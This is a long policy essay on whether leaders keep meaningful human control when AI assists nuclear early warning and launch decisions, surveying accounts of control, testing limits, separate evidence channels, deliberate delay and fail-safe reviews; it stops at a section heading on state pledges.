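Reactor engineers control a shutdown that happens too fast for any operator to influence, because they chose its limits beforehand, tested them and can answer for them. Whether a political leader can have similar control over a nuclear decision depends partly on what "control" means, which philosophers, lawyers and military researchers disagree about.

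In a hypothetical case, software that combines satellite and radar data alerts a leader, with 97 per cent confidence, that a nuclear attack is under way. The leader has three minutes to order the launch of silo-based missiles before the incoming warheads reach them. The leader sees the software's assessment and a map of likely targets, but not the underlying data. No missile launches without the leader's order, but nobody can affect how the software reaches its assessment.

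### A final veto

On the simplest account, the leader has control because the leader can refuse to launch, and this power has some value. A leader who has resolved never to launch on a warning alone can keep to that resolution in three seconds, whatever the screen shows. A leader may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the verdict, such as unwillingness to kill millions of civilians.

The veto helps much less if the leader would launch in response to a real attack and needs to know whether the reported attack is real. Article 36 (2016), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons policy, says that pressing a "fire" button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum standard, so it covers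 a person asleep at the switch as much as one who understands the system.

A person may also control the wrong part of a process. The leader in the example can stop the launch, but the verdict is the step most likely to go wrong. Military pressure tends to leave people with only the last step. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of NORAD, who told a Senate committee in 2020 that some systems should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. People would then make only the decisions that ethically require a human.

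### Article 36 and "meaningful" control

In March 2013 the British government promised that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But the Defence Ministry had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and that this could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that a person always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" might not rule out any weapon.

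Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It said the people responsible should know why the system has suggested a target and what the attack would do. Someone should have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the result. By 2016 Article 36 had added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users, and that people need time to judge and should be able to intervene.

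The leader in the example takes a positive action and could answer for it, but doesn't know why the software classed the tracks as an attack. No one can confidently predict how the software would behave in a real attack, either. By this standard the leader lacks meaningful control, even with an absolute right to refuse.

It is less clear whether the standard always requires someone to be able to step in. DiNapoli reads three of the four definitions he compares, including those of Article 36 and the Red Cross, as requiring an ability to intervene. He thinks this is too strict, because at least 30 countries already use defensive weapons that can act with little or no human intervention. But Article 36 itself says only that a capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for a system that operates for a long time.

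A ship's crew can control an automatic gun partly by knowing what its sensors respond to and by limiting where and for how long it is switched on. The larger the area and the longer the time, the less a commander can predict what the gun will do. A nuclear warning system runs permanently and monitors much of the world, so its operators cannot control it by setting such limits.

### Tracking and tracing

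The fullest theory of meaningful human control is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people control an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug lacks this control, because good reasons to stop would not stop them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to a whole system of people, procedures and machines.

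Their tracking condition is that the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. For the facts, they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Applied to a warning system, it reads:

if there were no attack, the system would not report one

if there were an attack, the system would report one

Both statements must hold across a range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Warning software trained on simulated attacks could similarly learn some feature of the simulations. Its 97 per cent confidence would not reveal this, because the tests used to calculate that figure might contain the same feature.

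Tracking also covers the leader's reasons. Suppose the leader would consider launching only against an attack large enough to destroy most of the country's forces. Software that gives the same output for one missile and for a thousand does not respond to that reason. The relevant reasons may also belong to legislators or designers, and the theory leaves the question of whose reasons count to moral and political argument.

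Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses a system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because they chose earlier to drink and drive.

Tracing fails if different people meet the two halves of the condition. Programmers may know a system's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. In the invented case, the engineers could easily know that their software has never been used during a real attack, while the leader, who will answer to the country, accepts the 97 per cent figure without question.

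A leader could close this gap before a crisis by spending a day with the engineers, learning where the number comes from and what has caused the system to make errors in tests. Van den Hoven makes a similar point about pilots, who normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot who could have checked the system beforehand but did not may be responsible for a collision that nobody could have prevented at the time. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

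Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view that someone must always decide shortly before each attack. But they also doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because a rule requiring commanders to understand a complex weapon does not give them the training or time to do so. Meeting their conditions for meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can still have meaningful control over it.

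### Orders written in advance

If control can come from earlier decisions, a leader might write those decisions down. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes this for autonomous weapons that act too fast or too slowly for anyone to follow. Devitt calls the document an advance control directive, modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide. The proposal does not concern nuclear forces, but its logic resembles that of the advance orders behind automatic retaliation.

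A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would run fast operations slowly in simulation so that people could examine each decision. Devitt lists nine things to specify:

- the system's capabilities and weaknesses
- the conditions in which it may operate
- the missions it may carry out, and their limits
- the legal and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
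- who answers for what, including the manufacturer
- safety procedures
- what to do with damaged equipment
- the records that investigators will need

In the invented case, a directive could state which sensors must agree and how large an attack must be before the leader will consider launching. It could also forbid a launch if any of this information is missing. The staff would spend the three minutes checking whether the conditions held, and the leader would not have to work out a policy under pressure.

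The difficulty comes when events depart from the plan. Under Devitt's scheme, the system compares live data with the directive's assumptions and scenarios, notes any difference and chooses among the actions it already has permission to take. A vehicle that unexpectedly loses fuel, for example, would plan for a shorter range. The machine cannot revise the agreement or go beyond the authorised actions. Devitt expects commanders to know when a system will halt, but the scheme has no separate step for an event that fits none of its scenarios. Without one, software that looks for the nearest match will pick a scenario even when none fits.

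The number of scenarios also grows quickly as a directive takes more factors into account. Suppose a nuclear directive distinguishes attacks by size, target, origin, type of weapon, state of the conflict and condition of communications, with four possibilities for each. That gives 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. A leader who spent ten minutes on each would need about 683 hours, or about 17 forty-hour weeks. In practice the leader would make decisions for broad groups of scenarios, and staff or software would decide which group an event belonged to.

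Devitt concedes that the medical precedent is discouraging. There is a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations about future care are detailed enough to cover what actually happens. A leader's aims may also change, perhaps because the adversary has a new government.

Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions for which planning may work, such as helping to find miners in a collapsed tunnel. Planning is much less likely to work in a nuclear crisis. But the objection is weaker against prohibitions than against permissions. An order to launch in certain circumstances depends on planners having described those circumstances correctly, but they can forbid a launch in every circumstance the plan omits without having foreseen any of them.

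### Control spread through the process

In the remaining accounts, people exercise control at many points instead of one. DiNapoli proposes that people have meaningful control if they can understand and shape a system's outcomes, whether as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors. Less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father who trusts his own child to stop at a road, because he has taught the child to, but takes a neighbour's child by the hand.

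DiNapoli is writing about targeting, but his rule can also be applied to the invented case. Engineers cannot test warning software against a real nuclear attack, so under his rule people should have more control while it operates, but three minutes leaves them very little. The Red Cross has also doubted whether control during development and deployment can make up for minimal control during use.

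Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the standard from weapons to decision support systems. Nuclear early warning is one of their two main cases. They argue that AI may fail to give leaders more time, because someone has to check its output. High average accuracy does not show that a particular warning is right. AI can make perceptual mistakes that no person would make, and its reasoning is often opaque. In simplified form,

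time gained = time saved in assessment − extra time spent checking

If software cut a three-minute assessment to one minute but its result needed three more minutes of checking, the leader would lose a minute. Only the checking that AI adds counts toward this loss, because officers verified warnings long before AI. A separate crew could also check the data while others briefed the leader. Nobody has published measurements that would settle whether AI saves time overall.

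Amoroso and colleagues want decision-makers to be able to assess whether the system's perceptions are true, form a considered judgement of its advice, foresee the effects of following it and filter what it offers. They propose three ways to make this possible:

- Designers should fit displays to the limits of human attention, and slow the process down where the stakes are high.
- Armed forces should say clearly who is responsible for what along the chain of command.
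- Training should teach people to question the software as well as operate it.

In the invented case, the display alone does not enable the leader to meet any of the four demands. Better training would help the leader question the verdict, but that is of little use unless someone can answer within three minutes. Slowing the process would help more, but no display can delay the deadline for launching before the warheads land.

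Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, propose a model called Synthesized Command and Control in *Losing the Loop*. In this model, software supplies speed and prediction, and people supply context, judgement and accountability. People must approve certain steps when a conflict crosses a defined threshold of escalation. The software's outputs must be transparent, and a log must record each decision for later inspection.

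Annett and Giordano describe five levels of autonomy, from software that sorts data to systems that direct themselves across complex environments. People make decisions directly at the lower levels, but at the higher ones they exercise authority through design, authorisation and policy, and it becomes harder to tell who is responsible. Commanders would adjust the level to the mission. High-risk situations call for more human involvement, while urgent ones can use more autonomy with safeguards.

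A nuclear warning is both high-risk and urgent, and the essay does not specify which should take priority. Putting risk first would require a person to examine the warning even if the deadline passes, while putting urgency first would give the software a larger role when an error would do the most harm. The model also counts "upstream design authority" as human involvement, so a threshold that an engineer set years earlier might be enough. The essay proposes the model but does not test it, and the model's log would be more useful to investigators afterward than to a leader with three minutes to decide.

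### Responsibility without power, and a vague standard

An arrangement that ties every outcome to a person may only provide someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. DiNapoli's example is the US destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. Nobody who developed or introduced the system is known to have faced any consequences.

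Fear of blame may also make people less willing to use a veto. Amoroso and colleagues note that operators who overrule software take personal responsibility if they are wrong, while those who follow it can blame the machine. A leader who ignored a real warning would seem to have failed the country, but one who acted on a false warning could say that the system had reported an attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial answer. Their tracing condition requires more than someone to blame, because that person must actually understand the system and be able to take steps against a bad outcome. DiNapoli would hold people responsible for the part they controlled. If a drone attacks the wrong person because a commander described the target badly, the commander is at fault. If its software confuses blue with yellow, the people who built or tested it may be at fault.

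After a nuclear war there might be no court or inquiry to apply such distinctions. Accountability would have to work mainly beforehand, by making engineers and leaders more careful about what they approve.

Critics also complain that "meaningful" is too vague to guide anyone. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that people use the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying whether they want to control the weapon system, its critical functions or each individual attack. In the invented case, whether the leader has control depends on which of these is meant. The leader controls the order to launch, but not the function that identifies an attack. Whether the leader controls the system as a whole depends on who approved it and on what terms.

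Article 36 replies that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague as "meaningful", and that the word marks a threshold for governments to define. DiNapoli sees the flexibility as a strength and compares it to the "reasonable person" standard in accident law. That comparison is weaker for nuclear weapons because courts have given "reasonable" a workable meaning through many cases. Nuclear launch decisions are too rare to do the same for "meaningful", so governments would have to define it through agreed examples and exercises.

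### Trusting a more accurate machine

All these accounts assume that human control is worth having. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI*, questions part of that assumption. He would choose a driverless Waymo taxi over an average human driver every time. He expects that within five or ten years AI will do intelligence analysis and targeting more thoroughly than a sleep-deprived 25-year-old. If so, it is hard to see why a leader with three minutes to decide should trust human judgement over the software's.

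Part of the reply is that a warning system, unlike a driverless taxi on real roads, has no record of accuracy in the real attacks it is built to detect. Waiting can also be the better choice even when the machine is probably right, as the earlier calculation about overruling a machine showed.

Even if the software never made a mistake and the leader knew for certain that an attack was under way, he or she would still have to decide whether to retaliate, against what, and for what purpose. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, makes this point in the interview. He agrees that AI will probably do much of the analysis better than people, but says nuclear use is "inherently a political decision". A president has to consider how allies, the public and the enemy's population would respond, and draws on personal experience and feeling as well as analysis.

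Vaddi's answer contains two claims that need separate support. The first is that AI cannot yet make such political judgements well, which could stop being true as AI improves. The second is that a person should make the decision however well a machine might perform. Article 36 supports the second claim by arguing that the laws of war depend on people who could break them and choose not to, and that a program that only carries out its instructions makes no such choice. Others, including the Vatican, have argued that it is wrong in principle for any machine to control whether a person lives or dies.

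If a machine would start fewer nuclear wars than presidents would, the principle of requiring a human decision would put more lives at risk. People who accept the principle must either accept that risk or argue that nobody could know the machine was better. The second position is much easier to defend at present, since there is no record of nuclear decisions on which to compare machines with presidents.

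Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who also took part in the interview, thinks removing the president from the first decision to use nuclear weapons would add substantial risk for very little benefit, at least for the United States. But he expects AI to make many decisions once nuclear weapons are in use, possibly including whether to use more of them. His position therefore supports human control over the first decision much more firmly than over later ones, which could determine how many people die.

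A leader convinced of the machine's accuracy could also decide in advance to follow it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person is still answerable for the result because they knowingly chose the method. Likewise, a leader who adopted a rule of obeying the software would be responsible for a launch. Because the rule would be an order given in advance, it would have all the difficulties of foreseeing a crisis.

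### What each account requires

The accounts differ most in when they require people to act.

| Account | Time | Knowledge | Means to act | Accountability | Possible if nobody can intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final veto | Seconds | None | Refusing to launch | The leader, however little they know | No |
| Meaningful control of each attack | Enough to judge that attack | Target, weapon, setting and likely effects | A positive act to start it; sometimes a way to stop it | Planners, users and those who maintain the system | Only for a system with narrow limits |
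| Tracking and tracing | Preparation beforehand | At least one person understands the system and its effects | Design, training and the choice to use it | Someone who also recognises their responsibility | Yes |
| Advance directive | Long planning beforehand | The system's limits and the likely scenarios | Written permissions and prohibitions | The commander who signs; the manufacturer for its part | Yes, for events the plan covers |
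| Extended control of decision support | Enough to check the advice | Whether the verdict is true and what acting on it would do | Revising or rejecting the advice | Named people along the chain of command | No |
| Synthesized Command and Control | Enough for each required approval | How the software reached its output | Approving or overriding at set thresholds | Commanders, with a log as evidence | Only through earlier design decisions |

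The leader with three minutes to decide has a veto and could have arranged for tracing and an advance directive beforehand. To have the kind of control Amoroso and colleagues describe, the leader would need either a second source of evidence that someone can check within the deadline or a policy that lets the deadline pass.

The tracking and tracing conditions could still be met if nobody could stop the launch, so they would not rule out automatic retaliation. A Soviet leader who understood Perimeter, switched it on and accepted responsibility for it would have met the tracing condition. The system could also have met the tracking condition if that leader wanted retaliation whatever had caused the explosions, but not if the leader would have spared a country that had fired by mistake.

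## Technical and organisational ways to keep control

Governments and engineers make choices years in advance that determine whether a leader has evidence to check or can safely let the deadline pass. The first of these choices is where to allow AI at all.

### Banning AI from named functions

The simplest measure is to keep AI out of certain jobs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends a ban on fully autonomous systems until people understand the technology better. Such a ban would prevent a war that no person had decided to start. The United States and China could easily accept it, but it would also change little, because both have already rejected letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

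*Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (Shanahan, 2026) argues that the gravest risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes "what commanders believe to be true". Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, distinguishes the exercise of authority over nuclear forces from the hardware and software that support it. A ban that covers only the exercise of authority would still allow AI to select and interpret the evidence.

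A broader ban needs a list of functions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) includes a ranking by Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT. In simplified form, it looks like this:

| Function | Example of AI use | Long's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Predicting which parts will fail | Modest or negligible |
| Planning | Sorting satellite images, choosing bomber routes | Fairly low |
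| Sending orders | Finding a working path for a message | Fairly low |
| Early warning | Merging infrared and radar data | Probably modest |
| Advising the president | Recommending options with pros and cons | Rises as the software does more |
| Directing a strike under way | Reassigning targets after a missile fails | High if the AI may redesign the attack |
| Deciding | Launching without a person | Extreme |

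The rating for early warning looks too generous. Long compares the risk of a false alarm from AI with the risk from today's semi-automated system, but he does not discuss what happens when one model combines data from sensors that used to be checked against each other.

Advice is the hardest function to ban cleanly, because American presidents already have a decision aid, a binder of reference material called the Black Book. Long imagines replacing it gradually. A tablet could first show the same pages, then link to databases. Software might later predict from the president's searches what he or she wants to know, and eventually recommend a course of action. Long thinks each change probably adds risk, but he doesn't say where to stop. One reasonable place is before the software starts predicting, because from then on software, rather than the president, would select what the president sees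 in a crisis, when nobody has time to review what it leaves out.

Bans also give up real benefits. Agahi describes software that could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, which might expose a false alarm. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only minutes to decide might weigh the military effects and civilian casualties of different strikes more carefully with AI than without it. That may be true, but it compares AI only with making the same rushed decision unaided. Participants in a workshop summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) pointed out that governments can give leaders more time to decide in other ways, some of them less risky. The federation recommends comparing those alternatives before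 adopting AI.

A ban can also weaken gradually if people move support tools into more sensitive functions. The federation's 2026 paper suggests "firebreaks", which would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before any such move. Without a firebreak, someone could change a setting in the Pentagon's planned software for identifying missile threats and remove the analyst from the process.

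### Limiting what the software can do

Where a government does allow AI, engineers can restrict what it can do. Software in a warning centre might read sensor data but have no outgoing connection to the missile forces. This protects against hacked or malfunctioning programs, even when their operators trust them completely.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) draws on nuclear safeguards to suggest limits for military AI in general. One limit is containment, which means that no single node should be able to reach the whole force and the nodes should not share one vulnerability. A hacker who took over one computer would then control only part of the force. Torges also notes that commanders have good reason to accept safeguards against outsiders but often resist those that constrain their own actions, such as requiring a second person to approve an order.

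Engineers must also decide what a system does when part of it fails. Berghofer's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) traces the term "fail-safe" in nuclear operations to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum on the bombers that took off on warning. The bombers needed a specific instruction to attack, so a broken radio would have prevented an attack. An AI warning tool could follow the same principle by withdrawing its assessment when its inputs fell outside the conditions that engineers had tested, leaving the crew with the separate sensor readings. However, an enemy could then disable the tool by jamming its inputs, so crews would need to be able to work without it.

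Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to discuss automated firebreaks in their command systems to block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Such a barrier can stop software from sending a forbidden command, but if a misleading assessment persuaded a person to send the command, the system would register an authorised human order and let it through.

### Safety targets and the limits of testing

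*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that states commit to a numerical safety target, such as a risk of accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million per year. A promise of human oversight does not specify how safe the result must be. The idea comes from reactor regulation, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had by 1986 set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Under this approach, the regulator sets the required outcome and engineers choose how to achieve it. The commission illustrates this with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or automatically.

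Such a target would expose a system in which people are present but catch few errors. It could also apply to countries with very different technology. However, testing alone could not show that a system meets it.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect record, the upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence is the value that would make such a record only 5 per cent likely:

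(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure support no stronger claim than a failure rate below 3 in 1,000. Supporting a claim that the risk of an accident is below 1 in 10 million per year would take 30 million years without one. The world has gone about 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch. Even if every year had carried the same independent risk, that record would rule out only risks above about 4 per cent a year. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A major software update restarts the count because the earlier trials tested a different system.

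Simulation could shorten the testing, but the result would apply only to the simulated world. A computer that simulated one year of warning data every second would finish 30 million years in less than twelve months. But suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator omits some event that would cause an accidental launch once in 1,000 years. That possibility alone adds an expected risk of 1 in a million per year, ten times the target. Deliberate deception is even harder to test for, because an enemy searches for an input that fools the system rather than picking inputs at random. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists this weakness and the shortage of training data among the technical barriers to trusting AI with nuclear decisions.

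Saltini and Pan's method is to divide an accident into steps that people can examine separately, using a diagram called an event tree. In their example, a program invents threat data. Backup systems might correct the error, or operators might catch it by checking the original sensor data. If both fail, the false data go forward and staff draw up strike recommendations from them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a program invents such data once a year, that the backups miss one case in 1,000, that operators miss one in 100 of the cases that get past the backups, and that a leader would launch in one in 100 of the cases that remain:

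1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 per year, or 1 in 10 million

Testing now looks more practical. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without a failure would support the figure for the backups. Another 300 would support the figure for the operators, if those trials used errors the backups had missed. But running 300 realistic trials with a president isn't feasible. The operators' figure also depends on their having separate evidence. If they checked a display that relied on the same faulty model and missed half of these errors instead of one in 100, the total risk would be 50 times higher, even with the same number of people in the loop.

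Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational causes of accidents. Countries might find that they cannot calculate the risk with confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. Saltini and Pan think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough. But a government under pressure to approve a system could choose optimistic figures for steps that nobody can test. The method is therefore more useful for finding the weakest safeguard than for certifying a figure for the total risk.

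Tests of the steps that people perform need to reproduce operators' working conditions as well as the data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also recommends measuring how often a model invents information when given the kind of military data it would handle in use, since a model that does well on public tests may do badly on classified radar reports.

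### Separate evidence and organised dissent

Once an AI system is in use, the best protection against its errors is information that has not passed through it. The strongest evidence for this is that direct sensor feeds exposed the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, although both faults were in ordinary computers, not AI systems.

A modern version could send radar data to the AI system and, over a separate line, to a simple display running different software. That would protect against a faulty model but not against a faulty radar, which would make both wrong. A more cautious design would keep at least one type of sensor out of the AI system, so that the crew could compare the system's output with data it had never processed. Engineers would also need to separate the two channels' communication lines and power supplies, and make sure nobody adjusted one channel to match the other.

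Keeping one sensor separate would make the AI system somewhat less accurate, because it would have less data. Engineers could measure the loss by running the system on recorded missile tests with and without the reserved sensor. If the difference were small, keeping the sensor separate would be a worthwhile safeguard. The United States is well placed to adopt this approach. According to the federation's 2025 workshop summary, the modernisation of American NC3 is still at an early stage, so designers can include separate channels from the start.

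Displays can also show uncertainty that a single score hides. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that opaque recommendations appear more certain than the evidence justifies, which pushes decision-makers towards action. It adds that Petrov could reject his console's warning because he understood how the satellites worked and knew they could fail, though his assumption about American strategy mattered at least as much.

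Instead of "ballistic missile, 96 per cent", a screen could show that the infrared satellite detects a launch, that the radar should have detected it two minutes ago but has not, and that one of three analysts disagrees. It could add that the model was not trained on any launches from that region. The crew would then know what to check next. But every extra line takes time to read, and the operators at Three Mile Island had far too many alarms. A model's estimate of its own uncertainty may also be wrong, so the screen should give more space to which sensors agree than to a second percentage. The case for any particular display rests mostly on common sense for now, and participants in the 2025 workshop agreed that researchers need to learn more about how people react to different ways of presenting such information.

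A second team could be assigned to argue that the warning is false, or that the best response is to wait. It would look for evidence the main team had missed and options the software had left out. Kimball warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure menus of responses that omit more creative solutions. A standing rule that the second team writes at least one option itself, without seeing the software's list, would reduce this risk.

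This would take little of the president's time. In Blair's schedule, the president starts deliberating nine minutes after a Russian launch is detected. A team that started work at detection would have more time than the president gets, and could present its case in thirty seconds. The drawbacks are that the team would need extra staff on duty around the clock and that the exercise could become a ritual. A team that always objects soon loses influence, and one that relies on the same model as everyone else has little to add. In the case of the Chinese ship, an opposing team would have helped only by asking for the evidence behind the report.

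### Deliberate delay

Responding slowly can be a safeguard. At the federation's 2026 roundtable, one panellist argued that delay can help calm a nuclear crisis, because diplomacy and other work between people take time and impose restraint. By contrast, the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy treats the adoption of AI as a race.

A government could require a fixed pause between an AI-generated recommendation and any order based on it, or forbid staff from passing on an AI assessment until someone has opened the original source. Outside a missile attack, such rules would do little harm beyond some lost opportunities on the battlefield. They would also help keep quicker analysis from producing quicker decisions, a danger participants raised at the 2025 workshop.

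The false alarms give a rough idea of how long a pause would need to be during an apparent missile attack. Officials took six to eight minutes to dismiss the November 1979 alarm. In 1983, ground radar could have shown whether the alarm was real about 15 minutes after the supposed launch, when real missiles would have come into view. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 fell into the sea after about 24 minutes. A half-hour pause would have been long enough for all three. But the first warheads of a real Russian attack on the United States would land after 27 to 30 minutes, so a president who adopted that pause would have to accept being hit before responding.

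### Forces that let a leader wait

A president can accept waiting out an attack only if enough forces, and some means of commanding them, will survive it. Missile submarines already provide much of this for the United States. The remaining step is to stop relying on launch under attack, and Kimball urges nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. The change would have to apply to war plans and exercises as well as official speeches, because Blair described a gap between policy and practice.

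The main objection, which Chambers and colleagues raised, is that an enemy who could count on hitting full silos would have more reason to attack. Take an invented state with 400 single-warhead missiles in silos and 600 warheads on submarines at sea. An attacker who aims two warheads at each silo and destroys 90 per cent of them leaves the state with 640 warheads:

600 + (0.10 × 400) = 640

If the state had launched in time, it could have used all 1,000 warheads. The attacker has used 800 warheads to destroy 360 and still faces retaliation by the remaining 640. It is hard to imagine a leader who would be deterred by 1,000 warheads but not by 640. The attacker also could not be certain that the state would keep its promise to wait, as long as its missiles could fire.

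That reply depends on the submarines. Without them, the same attack would leave 40 warheads, and a state in that position has a much stronger reason to launch early. AI could put more states in that position. The federation warns in its 2026 paper that an attacker might use AI to find and destroy previously hidden forces, which could tempt their owner to use them before losing them. A policy of waiting therefore needs regular checks that the submarines are still hard to find.

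A country that doubts it could retaliate has options other than automation. Long notes that if its civilians and military trust each other, it can name clear successors to its leader or delegate authority to commanders, and that the United States has done both. Naming clear successors seems safer, because delegation lets more people start a nuclear war.

Keeping the option to launch under attack, like automatic retaliation, helps deter a deliberate attack but increases the risk of a mistaken launch. For a country with well-hidden submarines, the added deterrence is probably small.

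### Reviewing the whole system

Individual safeguards can work well and still fail in combination, for instance if two of them depend on the same software. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that account for AI. Such reviews are independent, periodic examinations of everything that prevents accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Williams argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions and that engineers can test new technology adequately. With AI, all three assumptions may be wrong. Reviewers would also have to look beyond nuclear command systems, because AI used for intelligence and targeting affects what leaders believe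 in a crisis.

Only the United States is known to have completed comprehensive nuclear fail-safe reviews. The first ran from 1990 to 1992 and, according to Berghofer, led the Navy to add coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s. Congress ordered a second review in 2022. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet been briefed on the results, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says the review ended in 2024 and Congress was briefed. The initiative is probably right, because it worked with Congress to set up the review. The public still does not know what the reviewers found about AI, if anything.

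The main advantage of these reviews is that a state can conduct them alone. The European Leadership Network (2026) pointed out in a joint statement that they need no negotiation, treaty or verification. They do require money and staff time, and they expose some secrets, since outsiders must see classified systems to judge them. Both American reviews used semi-independent experts with that access. Reviewers also need to understand both AI and nuclear operations, and Williams notes that few people do. Reviews may also be slow to have an effect, as the first took at least five years to produce its one publicly known change.

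The two American reviews were also about 30 years apart. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces absorb AI over years rather than months. If so, a review every few years could keep up with most changes. But a supplier can replace a model overnight, so a major update should prompt its own smaller review. Reviewers could borrow from the testing standards of commercial AI, which are already partly public.

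The federation's risk assessment framework would cover the period between reviews. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, and two Pentagon policy offices would write a common standard for judging proposed uses of AI. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. The framework would fill a gap, since participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no American guidance or metrics for such decisions. But it is only a proposal, and it sets no threshold that a system must meet. STRATCOM would also be judging tools that its own staff want to use, which is a good reason to keep the fail-safe reviews independent.

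Organisations also need to keep monitoring their staff. The United States vets those who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, argues in the federation's 2026 paper that the programme should expand as AI spreads into nuclear command, partly because of reports that using AI has changed some people's behaviour. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits of what they do.

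### Time, knowledge and records

Giving up reliance on launch under attack restores by far the most time, because it replaces a deadline of minutes with one of hours or longer. Deliberate delay protects that time, and in a slower crisis it can add time on its own. Separate evidence channels and a second team restore knowledge to the people making the decision. Better displays can too, if those people have time to read them. Tests, safety targets and fail-safe reviews mainly inform designers and officials beforehand, and they improve control only if someone fixes the problems they reveal. Function bans and technical limits preserve a person's power to refuse, but they don't restore time or knowledge.

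Logs, signatures and routine reports only record who was responsible. If an officer has thirty seconds to confirm an alert marked 96 per cent, a log would only preserve the decision for investigators. A separate radar display could give the officer a reason to refuse, and a policy of waiting would give the officer more time to check it.

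## Laws, pledges and the problem of checking them

A government can put safeguards on its own nuclear forces but cannot impose them on a rival's, even though a false alarm on either side could lead to its destruction. Governments have therefore begun to promise each other publicly that people will stay in control.

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have made some statement of this kind, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which collects their wording. The count rose recently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that Russia and India still had no clear official position in October 2025.

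### What the seven states have promised

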